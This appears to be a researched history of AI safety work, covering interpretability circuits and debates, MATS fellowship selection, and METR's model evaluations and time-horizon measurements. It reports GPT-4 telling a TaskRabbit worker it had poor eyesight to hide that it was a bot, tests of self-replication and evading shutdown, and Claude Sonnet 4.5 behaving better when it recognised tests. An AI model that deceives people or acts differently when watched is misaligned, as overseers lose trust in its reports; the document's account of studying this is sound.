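Wang and colleagues tested their explanation more severely than most earlier researchers had tested theirs. They first disabled every attention head outside the circuit by replacing its output with an average, and the circuit kept 87% of the full model's score. This was weak evidence for their explanation, because a simpler circuit with half as many heads matched the full model even more closely, although it left out the backup and negative heads.

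A better test is to remove the same heads from the circuit and the full model, and check that both change in the same way. They did when the researchers removed heads at random or one kind at a time. But a search for the worst case found combinations for which the two scores differed by as much as 3.09, when the intact model's score was only 3.56, so the explanation was clearly incomplete. It also left out the layers between the attention layers, and the model can't do the task with most of those disabled.

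The circuit helped the researchers predict one of the model's mistakes. Since the model works by detecting a repeated name, they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" so that both names appeared twice. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Repeating "John" instead did not have this effect. Wang and colleagues admitted that someone could have found this trick without knowing about the circuit.

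Redwood also wanted a general way to test such explanations. Its paper *Causal Scrubbing* criticized the field for relying on improvised checks and personal judgement. The paper's method starts from a precise hypothesis about what each part of a network computes, then replaces the network's internal activity in every way that shouldn't matter if the hypothesis is true.

Suppose a network receives three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3. A researcher believes that one part of it checks only whether the first number is greater than 3. While the network processes 5, 6 and 7, the researcher can replace that part's activity with its activity on 8, 0 and 4, because 8 is also greater than 3. If the answers get worse over many such replacements, the hypothesis is incomplete. Redwood preferred activity from real inputs to the averages used in the GPT-2 study, because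 averages can put a network into a state it would never normally reach.

Redwood applied the method to induction heads and to a small model that checks whether parentheses balance, but acknowledged that a wrong hypothesis could still pass. The method did not become a common standard. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a history written mostly by university researchers, found that most interpretability studies still used improvised evaluations. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied statistical tests to several published circuits and found that two of them could lose 20% of their connections with little effect.

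### Software and lists of problems

Researchers outside the frontier companies could do this work only because they had models whose internals they could examine. OpenAI had published GPT-2, and EleutherAI trained and released larger models. In 2023 EleutherAI published Pythia, a family of models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. It trained them all on the same text in the same order and saved 154 versions of each during training, so researchers could see when a circuit appears and whether it also forms in larger models.

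They also needed convenient software. Neel Nanda, who had worked on Anthropic's first papers about language models, wrote TransformerLens, a free library for reading and changing a model's internal activity. Redwood used an early version, called EasyTransformer, for the GPT-2 study. According to the demo, the library is meant to keep the gap between an idea and its result as small as possible, so that research can "feel like play". The demo also includes code for newcomers to copy, with the Redwood circuit as the worked example, so beginners learned the tool and the method together from an example of good research. Redwood taught similar skills in a residency.

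In December 2022, Nanda also began posting a list of 200 open problems, rated by difficulty. Like MIRI's 2014 packet, it gave newcomers problems to work on, but many were small experiments that one person could start in a day. This probably made the list easier to act on than MIRI's or ARC's, although the list also drew people towards questions that suited small models and Nanda's own tools.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) was a later list of what the field still had to solve, written by a much larger group. Six of them, including Sharkey and Chughtai, were at Apollo Research, which is better known for testing models. Three were at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind. Others came from EleutherAI, METR, MATS, FAR AI, Decode Research and Leap Laboratories, as well as MIT, Harvard and two London universities. Small organizations were still leading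 the effort to define the field's problems, but by then they were working with companies and academics.

### What university researchers had already done

Saphra and Wiegreffe show that much of this research had precedents. By 2016, university researchers in natural language processing were analysing what neural networks learn about grammar. They studied individual neurons and attention heads, and trained small classifiers to find out what information a network's internal activity contains. In 2018 they held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, which immediately became one of the most popular workshops at Association for Computational Linguistics conferences. By 2020 the association's main conference had a section for interpretability.

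The TransformerLens demo traces activation patching to a 2022 paper on how models recall facts, by the university researchers Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace it to two papers from 2020, one led by Jesse Vig and the other by Atticus Geiger. Wang and colleagues at Redwood knew where their method came from, since they had cited Vig's paper and described path patching as a generalization of its approach. But newcomers who relied on the demo would have learned a shorter history. Several popular guides also start their account of the literature in 2021 or 2022.

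Saphra and Wiegreffe see this as an accident of the community's move from computer vision to language research. Studying circuits was a departure in computer vision, where most researchers were making saliency maps. In language research, the newcomers' goals and methods continued what others were already doing, but the two groups seldom met. Until mid-2023 the newcomers mostly posted on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum or talked in private chat groups, where many university researchers never saw their work. When they began publishing at academic conferences, they annoyed people who recognized their own ideas. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained that one paper failed to engage with about five years of research.

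The word "mechanistic" became confusing as a result. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings:

- In the **narrow technical** sense, it covers research that finds the causal steps inside a network between input and output.
- In the **broad technical** sense, it covers any study of a network's internals.
- In the **narrow cultural** sense, it covers research by people from the mechanistic interpretability community, which grew up around AI safety.
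- In the **broad cultural** sense, it covers all interpretability research, especially on language models.

The Redwood study meets the narrow technical definition of "mechanistic", and so do some university papers that nobody called mechanistic at the time. Nanda's guide to the field shows how much the word's meaning had come to depend on who was using it. In the guide, Nanda counts activation patching as mechanistic but excludes the 2022 paper on facts, where he thought the technique originated.

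Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older community and have an interest in showing that it came first, but Redwood's own citation supports them on patching. They also credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular. The new label attracted money and students. Open Philanthropy asked for interpretability proposals in 2021, and charities linked to effective altruism have since given millions of dollars in grants. University researchers began to adopt the label. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) call their theory in *Causal Abstraction* a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, although the Stanford work behind it goes back to 2020.

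University researchers already had the main experimental technique and would almost certainly have kept studying the internals of language models without help from safety groups. Redwood, Nanda and EleutherAI had more effect on how many people took up the work and what they practised on. They also gave it a different motive, since many newcomers came because they thought understanding AI systems might prevent a catastrophe. That made the subject vulnerable if safety researchers stopped believing it would help.

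### Does it make AI safer?

The debate over interpretability became much more prominent in 2025. In March, Google DeepMind researchers announced that they were giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, small networks that express a model's activity as a sum of a few directions, ideally with meanings people can understand. A month later Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for more interpretability research and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. He argued that opaque models are hard to use where the law requires an explanation, and that scientists learn little when a model predicts patterns in DNA or proteins that they can't understand.

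Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, took the opposite view. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) compare a neural network to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, and they argue that any explanation short enough for a person to understand would leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also cite the field's record, including DeepMind's months-long effort to trace how its Chinchilla model did one task. The parts DeepMind identified performed worse when the format of the question changed slightly.

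Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the practical returns have been "roughly nonexistent". Part of their evidence is unfair to mechanistic interpretability, because they count the failures of saliency maps, the method Olah wanted to distance his work from. Their point about size is harder to answer, because even in GPT-2 small, the 26 attention heads Redwood identified left much of a very simple behaviour unexplained.

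They recommend *representation engineering*, which looks for patterns across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them without tracing the underlying circuits. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, so he is also arguing for his own research. The paper that Belinkov accused of ignoring earlier research was one of Hendrycks's, on reading and controlling models in this way.

During 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind moved away from its main goal of fully reverse-engineering neural networks. The team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published late that year, that it would work directly on safety problems and measure progress with *proxy tasks*, practical tests that stand in for the real goal. It had spent much of 2024 making sparse autoencoders reconstruct a model's activity more accurately, without learning whether this made the autoencoders useful. Results on practical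 tasks were often poor. For instance, the team had expected detectors built from a few readable features to handle unfamiliar data better, but the detectors mostly didn't.

Their main example of the new approach came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it recognized them as tests. When Jack Lindsey's team weakened the internal activity associated with this recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. The result counts against the claim that studying a model's internals has no practical value. But it doesn't support the older programme much, because the team didn't need a circuit and the method closely resembles the one Hendrycks recommends. Nanda described a similar experience in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. In one case, subtracting the difference in activity between a single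 pair of prompts worked.

DeepMind's researchers said that their new work was no longer mechanistic interpretability in the usual sense and urged more people to join them, though they did not say that others should stop trying to reverse-engineer networks. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic replied that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories, and that demanding a practical payoff would drive out the most important science. Another reader answered that most progress comes in small steps. A comment evidently by Hendrycks welcomed the change but blamed the community for having deferred to Olah for so long.

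Other defenders made narrower arguments. A Stanford researcher, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, considered it reckless to dismiss an entire area, recalling that reinforcement learning went from deeply unfashionable to the most popular topic in AI in 2022. The discussion around *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique of DeepMind's new direction, raised the problem that if interpretability has to beat simpler methods on every proxy task, researchers will keep whatever improves the score, even when it teaches them nothing about the model. This is a good objection if the goal is understanding, but DeepMind's experience with sparse autoencoders shows the opposite danger, that researchers can work for months on a measure with no clear connection to understanding or safety.

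The argument was still unsettled in 2026, and researchers continued with both kinds of work. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field, treats pragmatic interpretability as its own research area. Researchers also kept using Redwood's example. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returned to GPT-2 small and the sentences about Mary and John because the answers are easy to score and there is a lot of earlier work for comparison. Some researchers now test whether AI agents can do interpretability research themselves, but a famous circuit is a poor test of this. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main groups of heads, though it credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood. An agent that seems to discover the circuit may therefore just be remembering it.

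## How fellowships and residencies assign people to problems

In recent years, fellowships have supplied many of the people who work on open problems. Fellowship organizers help decide which problems get more researchers by choosing the mentors, each of whom brings a topic, though they seldom tell anyone what to study.

The best-known fellowship is MATS, originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars and now for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. Fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks in the main programme, mostly in Berkeley or London, and about three-quarters continue for another 6 to 12 months. MATS had trained 446 people in four years when it advertised its summer 2026 cohort. It then went from two cohorts a year to three and added tracks for biosecurity and for people who want to found organizations.

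### Choosing the mentors

Each MATS mentor or group of mentors leads a *stream*, a research topic and the fellows assigned to it. In 2023 the leaders of MATS themselves chose the mentors. They considered how much a person's research might reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts thought of it, and what the person would do without MATS. They also worried that favouring one style of research might change the make-up of the field, since MATS had about 60 fellows at a time and estimated that the whole field had about 500 technical researchers.

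For winter 2024–25, MATS brought in outside advisers. There were 87 would-be mentors, who together wanted 223 fellows, and MATS expected to have room for 80. It shared out the places in five steps:

1. MATS listed about 100 possible advisers and invited about 30, of whom 12 were available. They worked at nonprofits, company safety teams, policy think-tanks and grantmakers.
2. The advisers rated the would-be mentors out of 10, concentrating on people in their own areas, and could recommend how many fellows each should have. The median candidate had four reviews.
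3. As a rule, MATS accepted everyone with an average of 7 or more. It also took some people with averages between 5 and 7, to make the research more varied.
4. MATS gave each mentor a number of places, based on the advisers' ratings and recommendations. For returning mentors it also used ratings from earlier fellows and from its own research managers.
5. The mentors chose their fellows.

MATS ended up with around 40 mentors and 80 fellows. It settled roughly how many people would work in each area before the mentors read any applications. If MATS gives four places to a mentor in interpretability and one to a mentor in agent theory, four fellows will study interpretability and one will study agent theory, whatever the applicants prefer. The numbers occasionally change. In 2023 one mentor found no applicant good enough and took nobody, and a few fellows have switched streams.

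MATS accepted some people with lower ratings partly because it suspected that its advisers, who were already established in AI safety, might share some biases. It kept the advisers' names secret at first, comparing the process to anonymous peer review. A reader objected that a breakdown of the advisers by field and employer gave outsiders almost nothing to check, and MATS later published some of the names.

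MATS accepted every would-be mentor in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026, so its choice of mentors now excludes far more research topics.

### How much of the research was interpretability

MATS has most openly steered fellows toward interpretability. In summer 2023, about a fifth of the fellows' final projects were in mechanistic interpretability, and a third were evaluations (tests of what AI models can do or tend to do) or demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. The following winter, interpretability made up 44% of the fellows' research. Neel Nanda mentored 10 of the 63 fellows. He chose them after a month of remote training, in which about 30 trainees read papers such as Redwood's study of GPT-2 and then did a trial project in pairs.

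MATS decided this was too much interpretability research. It planned to reduce interpretability to 35% in summer 2024 and to raise oversight and control from 17% to 27%. (Oversight and control is the study of how to supervise AI systems, including ones that may be trying to evade supervision.) For winter 2024–25, it accepted relatively few of the interpretability researchers who applied to be mentors. MATS says it did this deliberately to shift towards evaluations and oversight.

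Interpretability was still the most popular subject among both applicants and would-be mentors, so the cut did not come from a lack of interest. MATS, a small training organization, announced it about a year before Google DeepMind's researchers gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, so it was moving people away from interpretability well before the best-known public argument about the subject's value.

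The later figures are harder to compare:

| Cohort | Interpretability's share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | About 20% | Final projects, mechanistic interpretability only |
| Winter 2023–24 | 44% | Fellows' research |
| Summer 2024 | 35% (planned) | Fellows' research |
| Summer 2025 | 15% | 11 of 71 posters |
| Winter 2026 | 31% | 17 of 54 posters |
| Summer 2026 | 24% | 8 of 34 streams doing experimental work, without Nanda's |

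Of the figures from after summer 2024, only the two poster counts are comparable. Interpretability's share of posters doubled between the summer 2025 symposium, for which MATS (2025) lists every poster, and the symposium described in MATS (2026). Part of the increase may come from a change in labelling. In 2025 MATS filed several projects on chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) under oversight or evaluations, but in 2026 it put research on monitoring chains of thought under interpretability. Nanda's stream now accepts projects that don't study the model's internals, in line with his DeepMind team's shift to a more pragmatic approach.

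For summer 2026, MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* lists 8 experimental streams on interpretability, 11 on dangerous capabilities and 13 on control and oversight, with one stream counted under both interpretability and control and oversight. These counts exclude Nanda, who selects his fellows separately, and don't show how many fellows each stream had. Interpretability is still one of the largest subjects at MATS but probably no longer has the lead it had in early 2024.

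### Getting a place in 2026

The most detailed evidence on how MATS now selects fellows is a set of web pages dated 10 May 2026 (MATS, 2026). The pages name no author or publisher. But they draw on internal application records from five cohorts and on mentors' confidential ratings, and they recommend changes for the next round, so the writer almost certainly worked for MATS or with its cooperation. The tables are more trustworthy than the commentary, which sometimes contradicts them. According to the commentary, control and oversight streams count mathematical skill strongly against an applicant, but the table shows a small positive effect.

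According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for summer 2026, nearly twice as many as in summer 2024 by the count in its *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* Selection had three stages. In the first, a language model removed the applicants who clearly fell short, about a tenth of them. In the second, a language model scored the remaining applicants' materials, and 804 people advanced (the general description of the process gives about 600). In the third, they applied to particular streams, which ranked 189 of them. MATS made 126 offers and put the other 63 people on a waiting list.

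For experimental research, the second-stage score was:

total = 0.50 × research + 0.35 × technical skill + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine learning engineering made up half of the technical score, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. Before using the formula, MATS multiplied the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams in question, 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area and 0.60 if it was in a distant one.

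Suppose an applicant scores 8 for research, 7 for technical skill and 6 for soft skills. With a directly relevant background, the total is

0.50 × 8 + 0.35 × 7 + 0.15 × 6 = 4.00 + 2.45 + 0.90 = 7.35

With a distant background, the research score falls to 0.60 × 8 = 4.8, and the total is

0.50 × 4.8 + 0.35 × 7 + 0.15 × 6 = 2.40 + 2.45 + 0.90 = 5.75

A neighbouring background gives 6.75. If the scores run up to 10, even perfect research in a distant field would raise the second total only to 6.35. The formula therefore favours people who have already done work similar to that of the streams. That is sensible when a project has to produce results in 12 weeks, but it makes MATS better at adding people to existing lines of research than at bringing in ideas from elsewhere. MATS did leave some room for unusual candidates. Its *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* mentions three other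 ways into the third stage for people whose scores were too low.

MATS chose the weights in its composite score for applicants by judgement. MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* calculates which weights would have best predicted the applicants that streams ranked. Research would count for 57%, mathematics for 23%, software engineering for 15%, soft skills for 5% and machine learning engineering for nothing. These weights would have improved the prediction only slightly. When a ranked applicant is compared with an unranked one, the original formula gives the ranked applicant a higher score 67% of the time, and the fitted weights do so 71% of the time. Changing the multipliers for relevance made almost no difference. The test covers only the mentors' choices, so it cannot show whether the people they chose did better research.

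Among strong applicants to MATS, the application seems to be a poor guide to who will do well. In three cohorts, a commercial programming test called CodeSignal predicted who got in but not how highly mentors later rated them. MATS found that the full application explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. The true relationship may be stronger, because only admitted applicants received ratings.

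The application also asked people to rank the risks from AI. According to MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, MATS scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how closely it matched a reference ordering, to find out whether people wanted to work on AI safety "for the right reasons". MATS recommends keeping the score as a low-effort screen. The score probably identifies people who have thought about the subject, but it also favours those who already agree with MATS about what matters most.

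Some critics think that MATS now cares too little about its fellows' views. One complained in 2025 that by the end of the programme half of them could not explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. A MATS organizer rejected that figure, but agreed that fellows spend much more time on experiments, and less on reading about strategy, than they did three years earlier. He approved of the change because most mentors want people who can carry out research. They also disagreed about whether fellows were getting better or worse. MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* shows that mentors' average ratings barely changed, from 7.2 out of 10 in summer 2024 to 7.5 in winter 2026. But the mentors were not the same across cohorts, and they may have judged different qualities.

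### Who picks the project

A stream's subject still allows many projects. When MATS surveyed its fellows in summer 2023, about a quarter said they had complete control over their research direction. Another quarter picked from a list or received an assignment, and the rest were in between.

MATS streams in summer 2026 varied similarly in how much choice they gave fellows. A stream on benchmarks for cyber defence set the research direction and let fellows decide how to pursue it. In one on AI control, fellows could choose from a list of projects or propose their own. At ARC, a fellow and a mentor chose a project together, based on ARC's goals and the fellow's preferences. A mentor in agent theory hoped to settle on a topic with each fellow by the second week.

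In the "megastream", a large group of mentors shares one application process. Anthropic runs the megastream's opening session, where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and other organizations propose projects. Fellows have about a week to try some out and submit their preferences. From the second week, whoever proposed a project is normally its main mentor. Most earlier matching also takes fellows' preferences into account. MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* shows that of the 108 people who accepted a place that summer, 40 joined their first-choice stream and 66 joined one of their top three.

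Company researchers propose some of the problems that fellows study at MATS, an independent nonprofit. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026) describes one fellow joining a stream run by OpenAI's safety team in autumn 2026. MATS recruits and houses the fellows and helps to manage their work, but the research idea often comes from someone at a frontier company. Crediting all research by MATS fellows to small independent organizations would therefore overstate the role of those organizations in choosing the problems.

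MATS has more say over how fellows justify a project. Halfway through the programme, they must write a research plan. In winter 2023–24, alumni graded these plans out of 100, giving up to 20 points for describing the danger the research addressed, 40 for explaining how the research would help, and 40 for the planned work. A fellow with a well-designed experiment could still lose more than half the points for failing to connect it to a risk. The grades also counted towards decisions about who could stay on after the main programme.

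Fellows have another reason to choose projects with quick, visible results. At the end of that winter's programme, more than 60% of them considered their publication record an obstacle to a career in AI safety. One mentor later said that most of the posters he saw at a MATS symposium seemed shallow. He thought this was because fellows gain most from work that others can easily judge, even when a mentor would be happy for them to spend three months thinking.

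### What the alumni figures are worth

In its advertisement for summer 2026, MATS said that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security and that about 10% have co-founded organizations, including Apollo Research, Timaeus and Simplex. MATS specified in a reminder that the 80% refers to people who finished before 2025.

In the third quarter of 2025, 123 MATS alumni, perhaps a quarter of everyone who had taken part in the programme, answered a survey about their careers. MATS analysed 106 of the replies. Asked how the programme had helped them, 32 people named research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections, 21 a reference from their mentor and 13 individual support from staff. Skills were therefore named most often, although the commentary puts connections and the résumé first. The three answers about contacts and credentials did receive 75 mentions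 in all, which gives the commentary some support.

The alumni survey was voluntary, and MATS warns that respondents were probably more engaged and successful than other alumni. The employment figures also look wrong, since they list 94% of respondents from one recent cohort as working for AI safety organizations and 100% as working for frontier companies.

Nobody knows what alumni of these programmes would have done without them. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety, reviewed 17 training programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*. None had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. MATS was one of the more open programmes. In an earlier survey, 46% of its alumni replied, and 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would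 not have happened without MATS. But 30% of the alumni would have taken part without pay, and Thomas-Walters suspects that people that keen might have entered the field anyway.

She proposes comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. If the cut-off were 7.0, people with scores of 7.1 and 6.9 would probably be about equally able. If many more of those admitted were working in AI safety 18 months later, the fellowship would be the most likely reason. Most programmes are too small to do this alone, so they would have to combine their records. The 63 people on MATS's waiting list for summer 2026 would be a good group to start with.

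Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's two directors, replied that MATS exists to get strong people into AI safety quickly, whether or not they would have got there eventually. He also opposed a commenter's suggestion to choose fellows partly by lottery, because time is short and weaker fellows might waste the best mentors' time. That objection to a lottery is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to Thomas-Walters's proposal, which uses people MATS has already turned down. Kidd added that Coefficient Giving, a major funder, has studied MATS's impact in detail several times but has never published the results.

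Even a good comparison of careers would not show whether fellowships change what people study. In winter 2023–24, 24% of MATS fellows expected that without the program they would have done independent alignment research with no mentor, and 21% that they would have worked at a technology company on something else. But 74% of the mentors who answered said that mentoring took time away from the same projects they were pursuing outside MATS. So MATS mostly put more people on problems that someone had already chosen.

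Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research, says it would not exist without MATS. Jesse Hoogland, a founder of Timaeus, thinks its research programme on how models develop during training would probably have come about anyway, but more than a year later. Both have stayed close to MATS, so they are hardly neutral. Hoogland's more modest claim is easier to believe, because MATS selects people who were already likely to try something similar.

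### How other programmes differ

Other training programmes give the newcomer more or less say over the problem:

| Programme | Who picks the problem | Length |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | The mentor, often together with the fellow | 10–12 weeks, often extended by 6–12 months |
| REMIX | Redwood Research | Several weeks |
| ARENA | The course designers, except for a short final project | Four to five weeks |
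| SPAR | Mentors, who advertise projects in advance | About three months, part-time |
| PIBBSS | The fellow, with a mentor's help | About three months |
| Anthropic Fellows | Anthropic's researchers and the fellow, within areas set by the company | Four months |

Redwood held the REMIX residency in Berkeley in the winter of 2022–23 and chose both its subject and its method. Participants tried to explain what small language models do, much as Redwood had done with GPT-2, and tested their explanations with causal scrubbing. The residency let Redwood train many people in its methods at once and get to know possible recruits. Soon afterwards, Redwood moved most of its own research from this kind of work to AI control.

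ARENA, in London, is closer to a course. Around 30 people at a time learn to build and train neural networks, examine their internal workings and write evaluations. The exercises include the circuit Redwood found for completing sentences about Mary and John. ARENA has no large research team to hire its graduates, so they go on to other fellowships and employers. It therefore influences the methods newcomers use more than the problems they study. A summer course on viruses that infect bacteria similarly gave early molecular biologists a common way of working.

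SPAR operates remotely and pays no stipend, which allows it to take many more people than MATS. In one round in 2025 it accepted about 300, roughly three times as many. SPAR offered 137 projects in spring 2026, and applicants could see each project's topic and mentor before applying. In one, Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun of the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to detect signs of deception inside a model and stop the model before it acted. Janika Schmitt of Sentinel Bio supervised another, on regulatory precedents for checking orders of synthetic DNA. Academics can therefore use SPAR to find help with research they have already planned, and not all of its topics come from small organizations.

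PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, gives fellows the most freedom to bring their own problems. It recruits from fields such as biology, physics, economics and philosophy and helps people apply what they know to AI. It can select someone because of a background that might reduce their research score by 40% at MATS. It has kept a few fellows on as affiliates, but most have to find work elsewhere. PIBBSS has far fewer fellows than MATS or SPAR, so any new ideas it brings in start with few people working on them.

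Frontier companies also run fellowships. Anthropic's lasts four months and provides about $15,000 of computing power per fellow each month, according to the *Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker*, a third-party list of events and deadlines. The tracker also reports that over 40% of the first cohort joined Anthropic full-time. Anthropic sets the fellowship's research areas, supplies the mentors and then hires many of the fellows. Graduates of independent fellowships go to a wider range of employers, but the frontier companies recruit from those programs too. MATS tells applicants to the megastream that participants often go on to Anthropic, Redwood or OpenAI.

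## How METR and Apollo Research made model testing a standard practice

Beth Barnes's team at ARC studied what existing language models could do if people let them act on their own, while ARC's theorists worked on AI systems that nobody had built yet. The team started in 2022, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave it early access to GPT-4 and Claude. It worried mainly about a model that could copy itself to a new server, earn money to pay for computing power and evade attempts to shut it down.

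To test whether GPT-4 could survive and spread by itself, the team connected it to a program that let it run code, reason step by step and hand work to copies of itself. The researchers then tested it separately on parts of this problem, such as setting up a language model on a new server, running a phishing attack on a particular person and hiring people online for small jobs. GPT-4 was not capable of surviving and spreading by itself in these early experiments. OpenAI published the result when it released the model in March 2023, and added that the team had not tested the final version and could not train the model further for these tasks.

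In one famous episode, GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots off websites. A worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit asked GPT-4 whether it was a robot, and it answered that it had poor eyesight. Many retellings left out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser.

OpenAI had also asked more than 50 outside experts to look for problems with GPT-4, so ARC's contribution was the question it investigated, which a company had little commercial reason to ask. When the team left ARC in December 2023, it took the name METR, short for Model Evaluation & Threat Research.

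### From test results to law

A company can find a dangerous ability in its model and release the model anyway. In 2023 Barnes's team proposed that companies decide in advance which abilities would be too dangerous for their current safeguards, and test for them regularly. If a model developed one of these abilities before better safeguards were ready, the company would stop. The team called this a responsible scaling policy. A company's published policy tying test results to the safeguards it will apply is now generally called a *safety framework*.

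| Date | Step | Evidence of a link to earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes a policy of this kind, and Barnes's team publishes the general proposal a week later | Documented: Anthropic thanked the team for its help |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework | Sequence only |
| May 2024 | At a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promise to publish frameworks | Suggestive: Britain, a co-host, had already promoted "responsible capability scaling" |
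| July 2025 | The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most capable models for a framework | Mostly sequence |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow one | Documented for company practice, but not for METR |

Anthropic published the idea first, but its acknowledgement shows that METR's ideas were in use before METR published them. Anthropic worked out many of the details itself, including a scale of risk levels modelled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

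METR's influence is harder to trace beyond Anthropic. The companies in Seoul promised to define intolerable risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits, which is close to what METR had proposed. But several companies had their own frameworks by then, and the commitments could have been based on any of them. METR also gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for such models. It has plausibly had some influence on European policy, but its work with the office isn't evidence that any particular part of the code came from METR.

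California legislators noted in the law that leading developers already published frameworks voluntarily. They made this a legal duty but let each company choose its own thresholds. They also left out the duty to stop, which was the most demanding part of METR's proposal.

Under its framework, OpenAI treated the new models in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and added safeguards to match. It judged that none reached "High" for AI self-improvement. METR tested the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and concluded that it was below the framework's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement, according to R&D World.

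Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for when AI has "dramatically accelerated" AI research, which it defines as progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. In late 2026 Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that she thought Anthropic already had, based on a METR investigation in which she took no part. Outsiders can hold a company to a published threshold in this way, but the company still decides when to declare that it has crossed the threshold.

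### How METR measures a time horizon

People can't tell much about what work a model could do from a score of 80% on an ordinary benchmark. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed expressing a model's ability in human working time. A model's *50% time horizon* is the time a human expert takes to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time.

METR works it out in four steps:

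1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. METR averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean, which reduces the effect of very slow attempts.
2. The model attempts each task several times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. It finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

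The curve is a logistic one, which falls gradually from near 100% for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out the formula METR uses. Rearranged to show the horizon, it is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* × log₂(*h* / *t*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* the human time for the task, *h* the horizon and *b* the slope, which determines how much harder the model finds a task each time its length doubles.

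Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6. A four-hour task is 240 minutes long, two doublings above the horizon, so the right-hand side is 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2. The chance of success is then

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^1.2) ≈ 0.23

or about 23%. With the same slope, the model would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 12 minutes. A one-hour horizon is therefore a long way from being able to rely on the model for an hour's work.

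The horizon also isn't how long an AI agent can run, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% is an average across tasks, so an agent doesn't necessarily have an even chance on each task at its horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of roughly its own horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

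The chart of these horizons has been unusually influential for the work of a small nonprofit. A Google DeepMind engineer quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* said it introduced many people to the idea that AI will be important. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip describes it as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. Nguyen and Fithian write that it helped start the campaign to slow AI development, whose supporters include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

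### The figures for 2026 and their limits

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first four estimates come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the last comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every 196 days. Among models since 2023, it doubled every 131 days.

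The upper limits grow quickly because METR had few tasks that were hard enough. Of the 228 tasks in its January 2026 collection, 31 would take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest. The choice of tasks also matters, since GPT-5's horizon rose 55% when METR changed the collection. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

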